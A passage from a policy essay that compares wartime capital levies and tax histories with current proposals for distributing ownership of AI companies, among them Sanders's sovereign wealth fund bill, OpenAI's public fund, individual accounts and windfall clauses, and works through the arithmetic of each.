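To test the idea more generally, Scheve and Stasavage compared each country with itself over time, after removing changes common to all countries. Mass mobilization for war was associated with a top tax rate about 17 percentage points higher in the next five-year period. A different method, which accounted for each country's previous tax rate, gave an estimate of 15 points. Neither extending the vote to all men nor high inequality had such an effect. The wars also shifted the tax burden toward people with high incomes. In Britain, between 1913 and 1918, total taxes rose from 5.4 to 9.9 percent on an income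 of £100 and from 8 to 42.5 percent on an income of £10,000.

The countries in the worst financial trouble were not the ones that taxed the rich most, according to Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*. This is evidence against the idea that governments at war taxed the rich simply because they needed money. Democracies also seem to have raised top rates more in response to mobilization, which fits an explanation based on voters' sense of fairness. When each country is compared with itself, mobilization raised top rates by about 24 percentage points where elections were competitive and by only 1 point elsewhere. With the other method, that gap shrinks to 6 points and could be due to chance.

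Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, put more weight on power, arguing that mass war raises taxes on the rich only if the rich no longer have the resources to prevent it. Scheve and Stasavage reply that Britain and the United States, which suffered relatively little destruction, raised taxes as much as France did. But the rich can lose much of their wealth even in a country that suffers little destruction, which weakens this reply. Alfani (2024), in *Inequality in history*, cites an estimate that the First World War wiped out 59 percent of the wealth of Britain's 1,500 richest dynasties, compared with 38 percent for the general population. The new taxes may have caused some of that loss, so it is hard to tell whether the British rich had lost the power to resist before the taxes rose.

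Cato Institute's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's book, accepts the link between war and higher taxes on the rich but finds little evidence that beliefs about fairness caused the tax rises. Later experiments provide some of that evidence. In one, described in University at Buffalo's *When do people support taxing the rich?*, Alvarado, Querubin, Scheve and Stasavage gave nearly 4,000 people in Britain information about the Covid-19 pandemic. Reading that the pandemic had hurt the poor more than the rich did not raise support for taxing the rich. Support did rise among people who also read that the government was responsible, either because it had imposed lockdowns or because it had failed to tax excess profits.

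Alvarado also showed people in the United States, Australia, Chile and Argentina pairs of invented taxpayers and asked which should pay the higher tax rate. The taxpayers' incomes, income sources and sales tax payments varied at random, so Alvarado could separate dislike of state favours from a general wish to tax the rich or the lucky. People in all four countries took state favours into account.

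The respondents' answers had no consequences for them, and Britain did not tax the rich heavily after the pandemic. But the experiments help to explain the difference between Germany's two attempts at compensation. In 1952 owners whose property had survived the war paid people who had lost theirs, and nobody could claim that the people who were bombed had deserved it. In 1925 the terms were set by the state, which had caused the inflation and gained most from it.

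High wartime taxes lasted for decades before they fell. Juliana Londoño Vélez found that wars in which more than 2 percent of the population served continued to affect taxes after peace came, according to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015). Scheve and Stasavage, who looked at a longer period, think the rates fell because fewer people remembered the sacrifice that had justified them. They doubt that war will lead to such high taxes again, since armies with drones and guided missiles no longer need to conscript millions.

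### Does it take a catastrophe?

The historian Walter Scheidel (2025) argues in *The Great Leveler* that only violence and catastrophe have greatly reduced inequality, from the Stone Age to the present. He names four kinds of shock, according to History News Network's *What Tames Inequality?*: mass-mobilization war, transformative revolution, state collapse and deadly pandemics. Germany and Japan fit this account fairly well, because most of the fall in inequality there came before the post-war levies.

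But catastrophes have not reliably had this effect. Alfani's survey of seven centuries finds two long periods of falling inequality, one after the Black Death of 1347 to 1352 and one from 1914 to the 1970s. The plague of 1630 killed about 35 percent of northern Italy's population without slowing the rise in inequality. Since the Black Death, rich families had learned to use entails to keep estates whole from one generation to the next. Wages did not rise either, because merchants moved their money from manufacturing into land and so needed fewer workers.

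Before 1914, the only European war that clearly reduced inequality was the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648. In Germany the Gini index of wealth fell from just under 0.68 in about 1600 to 0.62 in 1650. Most other wars probably increased inequality, since governments paid for them with taxes that fell hardest on the poor. *War both reduced and increased inequality over the past ten thousand years* (McCoy, Birch and colleagues, 2025) finds similarly mixed effects.

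These cases show that a catastrophe isn't enough to reduce inequality greatly, but Scheidel claims that nothing else can. Sweden is a stronger counterexample, because it fought in neither world war and still became one of the most equal countries. Scheidel replies that the Second World War led Sweden to mobilize and raise taxes, which prepared the way for its welfare state. Income inequality also fell in much of Latin America in the 2000s without a war or revolution. That decline was modest, started from a very high level and later stalled, so it is only weak evidence against his claim about great reductions.

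Waldenström (2024) raises a more basic objection in *Wealth and History*, arguing that lasting equality came largely from ordinary people building up wealth and did not require wars or steep taxes to destroy large fortunes. In his account, western wealth once consisted mainly of elite fortunes and now consists mainly of what ordinary households own. But much of the growth in ordinary wealth followed the world wars, so his argument doesn't show what would have happened without them.

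Scheidel conceded to New Statesman (2017) that his thesis is "not black and white", because democracy, trade unions and social legislation interacted with the shocks. On that reading, a war may create the opportunity to reduce inequality, while institutions determine how much it falls and for how long. This is more plausible than the claim that only violence matters, but also harder to disprove. The thesis is also about how much inequality falls, which is a poor guide to whether people consent. The Russian and Chinese revolutions reduced inequality far more than burden equalization did, and they killed millions of people.

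### Too many features and too few cases

Eight yes-or-no features can combine in 256 ways, but the table has only twelve cases, so many other explanations would fit them equally well. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how each reset turned out, and is more likely to call the rules enforceable if the reset worked.

West Germany and Japan, two of the most impressive cases, had the same occupier and the same kind of defeat, and decades of rapid growth afterward made old losses easier to forgive. The Soviet zone's 1948 currency reform suggests that occupation isn't the whole explanation. Occupiers backed that reform too, and it gave small savers more generous rates, yet East Germans were eager to exchange the currency's successor for the D-Mark in 1990. This is weak evidence, though, because 41 years of communist rule came between the two events.

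Historians also write more about successes. Suppose governments carried out 100 secret resets and 20 worked. If historians studied 15 of the successes and 10 of the failures, a reader would conclude that secret resets worked 60 percent of the time, when the true figure was 20 percent. Failures under dictatorships are especially easy to miss, because nobody runs opinion polls there and the government may not publish its statistics.

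Governments also tend to change several things at once, which makes it as hard to tell why people accepted a reset as why the economy grew. Evidence from within a single country is more trustworthy because more of the circumstances stay the same. The 1948 poll suggests that people judge a reset partly by what they can soon buy, and North Korea's failure is consistent with that. The British experiment and the tax records suggest that people will support taking wealth from the rich if they believe the state gave the rich an unfair advantage. That belief needs some basis in fact, and Scheve and Stasavage warn that politicians can't invent one.

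No feature in the table appears indispensable, except perhaps the ability to enforce the rules. West Germans accepted a reform that cut small savings by more than 90%, rewarded hoarders and postponed compensation. But they had been living with rationing and nearly useless money, so a government whose country has full shops and sound money should not expect the same patience.

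## How AI could upset existing claims, and the proposals to reassign them

Transformative AI might well arrive in a country with well-stocked shops and a stable currency. The trouble would start with wages, which people use to pay their mortgages and taxes. AI could lower wages while making shares in the companies that own the machines much more valuable.

### Why capital's share might rise

Adding machines raises their owners' share of income by an amount that depends on how easily firms can use machines in place of workers. Economists measure this ease with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20 percent more machines per worker, σ is 2. In a standard model, capital income divided by wages equals c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ), where K/L is the number of machines per worker and c is a constant. The table starts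 from a capital share of one third.

| Machines per worker | Capital's share if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's number | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 times as many | 11% | 33% | 50% |
| 100 times as many | 0.5% | 33% | 83% |

Most studies estimate that σ is below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates that strongly supports this for the United States. They expect AI and robots that need no operators to push σ above 1.

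If all income came from capital and every kind of capital gained equally, the American Gini index for income would rise from 0.42 to 0.75, the current index for wealth. The highest national income index on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that the American index could reach about 0.95, because company shares would probably gain most and 42 percent of Americans own none. Private companies, which ordinary savers can seldom invest in, now hold 19 percent of American corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000.

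Albrecht accepts that capital's share of income could rise a lot but doubts that it will reach 100 percent. That would require machines that can perfectly replace people in every task, or a number of machines per worker that grows without limit. Even with σ at 2, a 95 percent share would take more than 1,400 times as many machines per worker as today. Investors will fund them only if they return perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year after depreciation. A machine that loses 10 percent of its value each year must earn about 14 percent, and one that loses 40 percent because better models keep appearing must earn about 44 percent. Rapid progress in AI could thus slow the build-up of machines while workers still earn a good part of national income.

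Albrecht also warns that taxing capital during the transition would hurt workers. If savers insist on a 4 percent return after tax, a 50 percent tax on that return means machines must earn 8 percent before tax. Investors then build fewer machines, and wages fall because workers have less equipment. This objection weakens as wages become a smaller part of people's income, though a tax that slows investment would still leave less to share.

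Where capital's share of income ends up matters less for existing claims than the dispute suggests. In one of Albrecht's own scenarios, it rises to between 50 and 70 percent. A rise to 70 percent would move more than a third of national income from workers to owners.

It is also uncertain which owners would gain. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect nearly all income to go eventually to the owners of chips, robots and other physical equipment. AI software might earn a lot at first, but its share would shrink towards zero, because software can spread to all the available hardware almost at once, while hardware would stay scarce. If they are right, a public fund that owned only companies that develop AI models could end up with the wrong assets.

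### Debts that depend on wages

A mortgage is secured on a house, but the bank mainly relies on the borrower's future wages. Suppose a household earns 5,000 a month and pays 1,500 toward its mortgage. If its wages halve, the payment rises from 30 to 60 percent of income. Selling the house may not clear the debt, because potential buyers depend on wages too. Trammell and Patel expect ordinary houses to gain little from automation. They point out that the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of a house's value comes from the building and from being near other people.

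Mortgage losses would quickly reach the banks. The bank in the earlier example has 100 million of loans and 8 million of equity. If a fifth of its loans default and it recovers 60 percent of each, it loses 8 million, which is all its equity.

Pensions differ in how much they depend on wages. A state pension that relies on current workers' payroll taxes loses income when total wages fall. A pension fund that owns shares might gain more on them than it loses on bonds and mortgages.

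Public debt is exposed to a fall in labour's share of income because governments rely heavily on taxing wages. In the United States, personal income tax brings in about half of federal revenue and payroll taxes about a third. A tax on wages raises t × s × Y, where t is the tax rate, s is labour's share and Y is output. With a rate of 25 percent, a labour share of 60 percent and output of 100, the state collects 15. If labour's share halves, it collects 7.5 if output stays the same, 15 if output doubles and 22.5 if output triples.

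Workers' pay can also rise while their share of the economy shrinks, if the economy grows enough. Mortgages and pensions are in danger if AI replaces workers faster than it raises output, or if it ruins some occupations while others prosper. There is little sign of a general collapse so far, but the AI company Anthropic (2026) cites evidence that employment has grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the American occupations most exposed to AI.

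If wages fell quickly, all of these claims could weaken together. Governments usually rescue banks with taxpayers' money, but the taxpayers would be losing their wages. A state could still honour its bonds and protect deposits by taxing the owners of the machines. So even someone whose only asset is a savings account has an interest in whether the state can tax or own the machines.

### Cash, a state fund or personal shares

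In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) sort the main proposals by how much control over capital they give citizens. Universal basic income gives everyone cash. A sovereign wealth fund owns shares for the state, which pays out the income or spends it on public services. Universal basic capital gives each citizen shares of their own.

A tax, a state fund and a transfer of shares can all produce the same incomes at first, with differences appearing later. Suppose Ann owns nothing and Ben owns companies that pay him 100,000 a year. A 20 percent tax on Ben's income, with the revenue split equally between them, leaves Ann with 10,000 and Ben with 90,000. So does a state fund that owns 20 percent of the shares and splits its dividends equally between them, or a law that gives Ann 10 percent of the shares.

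| | Cash from a capital tax | State fund | Personal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's income in the first year | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Her income once profits double | 20,000, or 10,000 if the payment is fixed | 20,000, if the fund pays it out | 20,000 |
| If the companies move abroad | The state may lose the tax | Dividends continue | Dividends continue |
| Who votes with the transferred shares | Nobody, as Ben keeps them all | The state | Ann |
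| If Ann needs money now | She waits for the next payment | She waits for the next payment | She can sell, unless the law forbids it |

Growiec and colleagues favour either universal basic capital or a basic income that is funded by capital taxes and grows with capital income. An equal payment leaves the gap between Ann and Ben unchanged, so only the tax that pays for it narrows the gap. But Ben would have reason to hide income from the tax and to lobby for the payment to grow more slowly than his profits. Personal shares avoid that problem, but Growiec and colleagues want to ban people from selling them because ownership could otherwise become concentrated again. They think a tax on the use of AI models could help at first but would eventually raise little, since they expect software to earn a share of income that shrinks towards zero.

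The case for giving people capital instead of cash is partly political. Industrial economies needed workers, who could strike if the rich ignored them. Citizens who live on state payments and whose work nobody needs would have less leverage. The most extreme option that Trammell and Ho consider would replace the strike by giving citizens devices to switch off particular machines. They also give the counterargument that rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. This is only partly reassuring, because most voters have a personal reason to support the elderly, since they expect to be old one day, but the owners of the machines may not expect to become poor.

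A government could also hand out cash and let people choose whether to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give several reasons why that might not be enough. People may save too little because they are used to living on wages. Widespread ownership may protect everyone, including people who would not have bought shares, from a few very powerful owners. And a large public fund can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers.

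### Half of every large AI company

In June 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders made the most drastic proposal. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would cover any company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI, which includes data centres, the chips and other equipment inside them, advanced robots, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations.

Each company would have to issue enough new shares for the government to own half of it. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, and someone who owned 10 percent would then own 5 percent. The company would not need cash to pay the tax, and nobody would have to sell anything. The government would receive the same proportion of every class of share, so founders could not keep control through special shares with extra votes.

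Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but whenever a company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the government an equal number. Suppose a company is worth 200 million after the initial tax and raises 10 million from new investors, which makes it worth 210 million. The government owns half, or 105 million, and the new investors have shares worth 10 million. The old private owners are left with 95 million, down from 100 million before the new shares were issued.

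Companies that later passed the threshold would also owe half their shares. A start-up with receipts of $199 million would owe nothing, while one with receipts of $201 million and a market value of $5 billion would give up a stake worth $2.5 billion.

The bill would also give companies that mix AI with other business 90 days to separate the two, and the tax would fall only on the AI part. The new AI company could not share directors with a non-AI company, lend to one or belong to one. An office-software company, for example, could no longer own part of an AI lab. To stop companies from escaping the tax by moving abroad, the bill would generally still treat a company that moved its headquarters as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, unless it did substantial business in its new country. A company that paid too little tax could have to give up 60 percent of its shares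 instead of 50.

A seven-member commission would manage the fund, vote its shares and appoint directors to company boards. These directors could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit. The president would choose the commissioners with the Senate's consent, four from lists provided by the Senate majority leader and three from lists provided by the Speaker of the House. These two leaders often belong to the same party, but no more than four commissioners could belong to any one party. The president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

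Sanders argues that the public should share in AI companies' wealth because they built their models from humanity's books, code and conversations. Critics reject the comparison with existing funds in Norway and Alaska. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute objects in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that those funds hold revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders would have to take shares in AI companies from private owners.

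### From $7 trillion to $1,000

At current valuations, the fund would hold $7 trillion and could pay more than $1,000 a year to everyone in America, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. The arithmetic is correct, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,023 for each of about 342 million people.

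The payment is much less certain than the division. The bill would only authorize Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year, minus running costs. Congress could also spend the money on health care, education or housing, which would reduce the payments. Payouts could not require the fund to sell shares, so most of the cash would probably have to come from dividends. Private shareholders receive the same dividend per share as the government, so paying the fund $350 billion would mean paying them $350 billion as well. Companies worth $14 trillion would have to distribute $700 billion a year, but many want to spend their money on data centres.

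The press release also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if share prices fell. That is misleading, because a fund that owns half the shares bears half the loss, although the government would have paid nothing for its shares. If share prices fell by 40 percent, the yearly payment would drop to about $614.

Ordinary savers would bear some of the cost of the transfer. For example, a worker with $50,000 in a retirement fund might have 30 percent of it, or $15,000, in AI businesses. The new government shares would halve the value of that holding, and the worker would need seven and a half years of $1,000 annual payments to make up the loss. Someone with no shares would gain from the first payment onward.

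### OpenAI, the White House and Anthropic

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in the developers of leading AI models and in companies that use AI. Its returns could go to American households (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI would give shares to the fund voluntarily. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants each leading AI company to contribute 5 percent (cited in Moon, 2026).

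Private investors value OpenAI at more than $850 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. A 5 percent stake would be worth about $42.5 billion, or $124 for each American. If the fund paid out 5 percent of its value annually, as in Sanders's bill, each person would get about $6 a year. Including more companies would make the payments larger, but a 5 percent stake in the companies covered by Sanders's bill would pay only a tenth as much as the 50 percent stake he proposes.

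Even a small stake could influence how the government treats the company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. News of the talks came six days after OpenAI delayed the full release of a model at the government's request, according to Tom's Hardware.

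President Donald Trump has welcomed the idea, saying that if companies give something back, "the public will become very rich". Vice President JD Vance says that Trump prefers shares to cash payments. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the administration was split over who would own the shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the shares into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. A fund would leave the shareholder votes with the state, while the accounts could give families property of their own.

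Anthropic favours individual accounts too. Its policy framework of June 2026 would extend the existing children's accounts to young adults and workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. People could withdraw money to retrain or move, and shares in AI companies could supply part of the funding. Anthropic wants to start while unemployment is still around 5 percent because the accounts need years to grow, and it admits that they would not help much with sudden job losses. If unemployment reached about 10 percent, it would extend unemployment insurance automatically and support rules to slow the displacement of workers. If unemployment rose above its historical peaks, Anthropic would create new ways to redistribute income, according to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*.

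Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a universal basic income if AI permanently lowers demand for labour. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it, Fortune (2026) reports.

None of the plans for a public stake had made much progress by autumn 2026. In June, Roll Call (2026) described Sanders's bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and in July Axios described OpenAI's talks with the government as very preliminary. In October, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still treated an AI wealth fund as an idea under discussion.

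### What the public thinks

The proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund is more popular with Americans than with Congress. In a survey of 1,690 American adults in late June, 69 percent supported it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Support was 82 percent among Democrats, 77 percent among independents and 59 percent among Republicans.

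Verasight showed some randomly chosen people a version of the question that named Sanders. Support in that group was 64 percent overall and 48 percent among Republicans. If half the sample saw each version, chance alone could explain the 5-point overall gap between the two versions.

Respondents answered a short question about a plan that most had probably not heard opponents attack. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, lists objections about property rights, investment and the wording of the survey. California's voters rejected a much smaller levy on billionaires that November, after a well-funded campaign against it. But Americans may not trust the companies' own plans more. In the same Verasight survey, only 9 percent thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public.

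### Sudden resets and gradual taxes

| Proposal | What citizens would get | How the transfer would happen | Sudden or gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Cash or services from a state fund | Half of each company's shares after about 90 days, then half of later share issues | Sudden, with a continuing levy |
| OpenAI's fund | Possibly cash from a public fund | Voluntary gifts of perhaps 5 percent | Sudden but small |
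| AI shares in Trump Accounts | Shares in individual accounts | Not settled | Unclear |
| Anthropic's accounts | Savings and shares in individual accounts | Coverage grows in stages | Gradual |
| Amodei's basic income | Cash | Taxes on companies or capital gains | Gradual |
| Trammell and Patel's global capital tax | Depends on how governments spend it | A progressive tax on capital or its income | Gradual |

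Only Sanders's bill is a reset on the scale of the historical cases. Under it, the state would forcibly change the ownership of existing claims within months, though in just one industry. OpenAI's plan would also transfer shares all at once, but the companies would give them voluntarily.

Few proposals for responding to AI seem to involve cancelling debts or issuing a new currency. Growiec and colleagues summarize the proposals as basic income, basic capital, state permits for computing power and robots, and taxes on everything from robots to land. Neither that list nor Sanders's bill includes a debt cancellation or a currency reform. Someone may still have proposed one, but there is a good reason for the lack of interest, since neither measure would change who owns the machines.

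Debt relief could still become urgent if wages fell quickly. The household whose pay dropped from 5,000 to 2,500 a month has 1,000 left after its mortgage payment, compared with 3,500 before. Cutting the payment from 1,500 to 750 would leave it 1,750 to live on, and the bank might collect more that way than by selling the house in a falling market. But if many borrowers needed such a cut at once, their banks might not have enough equity to absorb the losses.

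## Testing AI wealth proposals against the historical record

No country has yet distributed ownership of its AI companies, but the main proposals for doing so resemble things that governments have tried before. Sanders's bill is a capital levy payable in shares. Giving AI shares to individuals would be a kind of voucher privatization, and a public stake agreed before the profits arrive is closer to an ordinary investment. Unlike most of the earlier governments, a rich country would start with functioning courts, well-stocked shops and good ownership records, but it would not have a lost war to justify the measure.

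### Taking half the shares at once

Sanders's U.S. Senate bill went to committee on 18 June 2026 and would take effect 90 days after becoming law. Germany and Austria gave similar warning of their levies after the First World War, and a lot of money left both countries. Shareholders have less chance to avoid a loss by selling, because the share price falls as soon as investors think the law might pass. If a share is worth 100 and investors see a 50 percent chance that the law will pass and halve its value, buyers will offer only 75. Whoever owned the share when the news broke has then lost 25, even if they sell at once.

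Companies, researchers and new investment can still leave. The U.S. Senate bill would treat a relocated company as American if its managers still worked mainly in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income was there. But researchers could resign and start a company in another country. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, the law article behind the bill, Bearer-Friend and Polcz (2025) accept that such a tax would reduce investment and might slow AI down, but they think the harm AI already does is worse.

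Collecting the tax in shares avoids the need to value assets, which was a difficulty with earlier levies. Japanese officials had to put a price on every house, and owners had reason to dispute it. A government that receives half of a company's shares owns half of the company, whatever it turns out to be worth. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the cost would fall mainly on shareholders, who can best afford it.

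Valuation becomes a problem again when the fund has to pay people. The yearly payout would be 5 percent of the fund's average value, and the Treasury would value companies without a market price using the last share sale, an appraisal or another reasonable method. A high estimate would let Congress spend more. The fund would also need cash, and Cameron notes that 5 percent is roughly ten times what technology companies usually pay in dividends. At a dividend yield of half a percent, $7 trillion of shares would bring in $35 billion, or about $102 per American, instead of the $1,023 needed for a 5 percent payout.

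The fund could sell shares to make up the difference. If it sold 5 percent of its holding every year, its stake would shrink from 50 percent to about 30 percent in ten years. Cameron therefore argues that the government can use its shares to control the companies or to fund its spending, but can't do both indefinitely. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest borrowing against the shares, which delays the choice but adds interest.

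Cameron also doubts that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, because the government would be taking half of each company partly to slow it down. Issuing new shares does not by itself make a company less valuable, but political control might. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that shareholders could not sue the fund's directors for putting public goals ahead of profit. The same public body would also have directors at competing companies, and American law normally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors. The bill forbids the fund to coordinate rivals, but this would be hard to enforce when all its directors have the same instructions. Supporters want public directors because they could block harmful decisions. DeHaven warns in Leddy's report that the government would still be buying from, taxing and investigating companies it half owned.

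### A tax that each company pays once

West Germany's levy of 1952 taxed what people had owned on one day in 1948, so a firm founded in 1950 owed nothing. Under Sanders's bill, an AI company founded in 2030 would owe half its shares once its yearly receipts passed $200 million, and investors would know that from the start. For new companies, the levy would work like a permanent 50 percent tax on success. Suppose a start-up needs $80 million and has a one in ten chance of becoming worth $1 billion. Its expected value is $100 million, so investors fund it. If they had to give up half the company when it succeeded, the expected value of their stake would fall to $50 million, and they would not fund it.

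Exempting newcomers would be awkward too, because owners could move their business into new companies, and any newcomer would have an advantage over rivals that had paid. Bearer-Friend and Polcz would also tax companies that qualify later. But they want a stake too small to give the state control, and they warn that an annual tax would eventually give it control even at a low rate.

The charge on later share issues is harder to defend. In the earlier example, a company worth 200 million raised 10 million by selling shares, and its old private owners lost 5 million. They would break even only if the new money funded a project worth at least 20 million. If the company borrowed the 10 million instead, the project would only have to be worth 10 million. AI companies would therefore have a strong reason to borrow, and heavy debts would make them more likely to fail if profits fell short. The charge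 does stop companies from shrinking the public's percentage by issuing more shares, but giving the fund a right to buy new shares at the same price as everyone else would do that with less damage.

Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* warns that a government that has taken shares once might do so again, and that investors may leave before it does. The usual reassurance is that the shares were taken for an exceptional reason, such as a war. It helps that transformative AI would arrive only once. But unlike a war, it has no end date, and every jump in profits would give politicians a new reason to ask for more. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that companies are already at the mercy of the government. They cite executive branch directives that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model abruptly, and argue that a statute would be more predictable.

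Courts would have to decide whether the measure was a tax or a taking of property, which would require the government to compensate the owners. According to Bearer-Friend and Polcz, American courts tend to treat a demand for something interchangeable, such as money, as a tax and a demand for a specific asset as a taking. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, but whether shares also qualify is untested. Germany's burden equalization survived in court partly because it fell on all owners alike, whereas this levy would fall on one industry. A long lawsuit would also do damage, just as American firms with gold clauses cut investment while they waited for the 1935 ruling.

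### Shares for every citizen

Dividing $7 trillion of AI shares equally would give each American about $20,500, far more than a Russian voucher was ever worth. Shares in listed companies also have a published price, so nobody would have to guess the value of what they were selling.

Some people would still sell at once, and some of them would have good reason to. A woman who owes $5,000 on a credit card at 20 percent pays $1,000 a year in interest, while her AI shares might pay $100 in dividends. If the law forbids her to sell, she has to hope the shares rise fast enough to make up for the interest. She might also sign over her future dividends to a lender for cash, probably on poor terms, so the law would have to ban that as well.

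A ban on selling AI shares may be justified because wages may not come back, and someone who sells at 25 and has no income at 60 will need support from everyone else. But a ban also forces people to keep their money in one industry. Windfall Trust points out that the profits from AI may go to the suppliers of AI companies or to the firms that use the technology, or the benefit may reach consumers as lower prices. People who could not sell would then be left with shares in companies that missed those gains. It seems better to let them swap AI shares for a broad fund and withdraw a limited amount each year, which would protect most of the capital while allowing for sales that make sense.

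Managers of American companies would find it harder to cheat small shareholders than Russian managers did, but control is a bigger worry. Each of the more than 300 million owners would have almost no influence. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect most to be passive, so they think a public fund would offer more scope for influence. If people handed their shares to private funds, a few fund managers would cast most of the votes, as in the Czech Republic. American regulators would probably prevent the theft that followed there, but not the concentration of power. If the shares carried no votes, the founders would stay in charge.

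Alaska's oil fund pays residents but gives them no shares to sell. The bill's findings list yearly payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Alaska's politicians set the amount, so the payments depend on the state budget as well as the fund's investments. Shares in individual accounts would give people a firmer legal claim, though companies can also cut their dividends.

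Other proposals would give more to the people whose work trained the models. RadicalxChange (2026) describes a memo proposing that people who contribute data own a share of the trained model in proportion to their contribution. This would reward a prolific writer but give little to a lorry driver who lost a job to AI. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that much of the training data consists of ordinary posts on sites like Reddit, whose many authors would be very hard to identify and pay. West Germany faced a similar choice between restoring what people had lost and meeting their needs, and it did some of both.

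### Agreeing before the profits arrive

A windfall clause is a company's promise to share its profits if they become extraordinarily large. A company might promise half of any yearly profit above 1 percent of world output (roughly $1.2 trillion). If it earned $2 trillion in a year, it would owe $400 billion, a little under $50 for each person in the world. The promise costs shareholders about $4 billion a year on average while the chance of such a profit is 1 percent a year, but $400 billion a year once the profit is certain.

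The company then has a strong incentive to look for a way out. This is the time inconsistency problem, usually applied to governments that are tempted to break their promises. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. In 2025, long before anyone reached the cap, OpenAI replaced it with ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about a quarter of the company but lost its claim to everything above the cap. A windfall clause would need an outside party with the right to enforce it.

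A government can also acquire shares early. The United States took a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel while settling an earlier grant, and by July 2026 the stake was worth five times what the government had paid, according to Wilkins and Tucker's *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026). They favour public stakes but complain that the public had almost no say in this one. The Intel gain is weak evidence of how the government's stakes in more than two dozen other companies will perform.

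Bearer-Friend and Polcz distrust voluntary deals with AI companies. They expect the companies to want lighter regulation in return, and a later administration could undo the agreement. OpenAI's offer of 5 percent supports their distrust. Cameron cites a news report alleging that Altman privately denied any such plan, and Trump said only "I might" in October.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, see public stakes as insurance, because AI shares should rise in value just when taxes on wages bring in less. The government would need a very large holding. In the earlier example, halving labour's share cut wage-tax revenue from 15 to 7.5 percent of output. A fund paying out 4 percent a year would need assets worth 187.5 percent of output to fill that gap. If AI shares rose fivefold, the government would first have to buy shares worth 37.5 percent of output, or roughly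 $12 trillion in the United States. Fortune (2026) lists where the money would come from among the hard questions any such fund must answer.

A large fund would also tempt politicians. The Hoover Institution describes how Canada protects its national pension fund, which manages more than C$700 billion. An independent process selects the directors, the money is legally separate from the budget, and changing the law requires broad agreement between the provinces and the federal government. These rules reduce political pressure without removing it. Sanders's commission would have less protection, since Congress alone could change its instructions by passing a law.

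### How much to harvest

Korinek and Lockwood agree that a surprise levy on existing capital would be the most efficient tax in theory, but they reject it in practice because investors would fear a repeat and many people would call it expropriation. As long as humans do most of the consuming, they prefer a consumption tax. Adding a tax at rate τ to every price has the same effect as taxing wages and existing wealth at τ/(1 + τ), so a 100 percent consumption tax works like a 50 percent levy on both. Someone with 1 million keeps it all, but it buys only what 500,000 used to.

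The tax doesn't require anyone to decide which companies count as AI companies, and it doesn't penalize saving. But it would burden retired savers as well as billionaires, and such a high rate would encourage smuggling and evasion. Equal payments to everyone would more than offset the tax for people who own little.

The consumption tax would fail if AI systems came to own most capital and spent it on purposes of their own. Korinek and Lockwood treat that case like managing a forest. Harvesting more wood now leaves fewer trees to grow. Each year the AI system spends part of its resources, the government takes a share τ of the rest for people, and the remainder becomes next year's capital. Let β be the weight people give to next year's wellbeing compared with this year's. If wellbeing depends on the logarithm of income, the best constant rate maximizes

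ln τ/(1 − β) + β × ln(1 − τ)/(1 − β)²

The first term is the benefit of taking a larger share every year, and the second is the loss from slower growth. The total is highest when τ = 1 − β. With the common estimate of 0.96 for β, the rate is 4 percent. If people value extra income much less once they are rich, and capital would grow by 20 percent a year without the tax, the best rate is about 11 percent. The table starts from capital of 100.

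| Yearly tax rate | Paid to people in year 1 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.8 | 17.2 | 70.6 |
| 11% | 13.2 | 23.9 | 46.1 |
| 50% | 60 | 0.6 | 0.004 |

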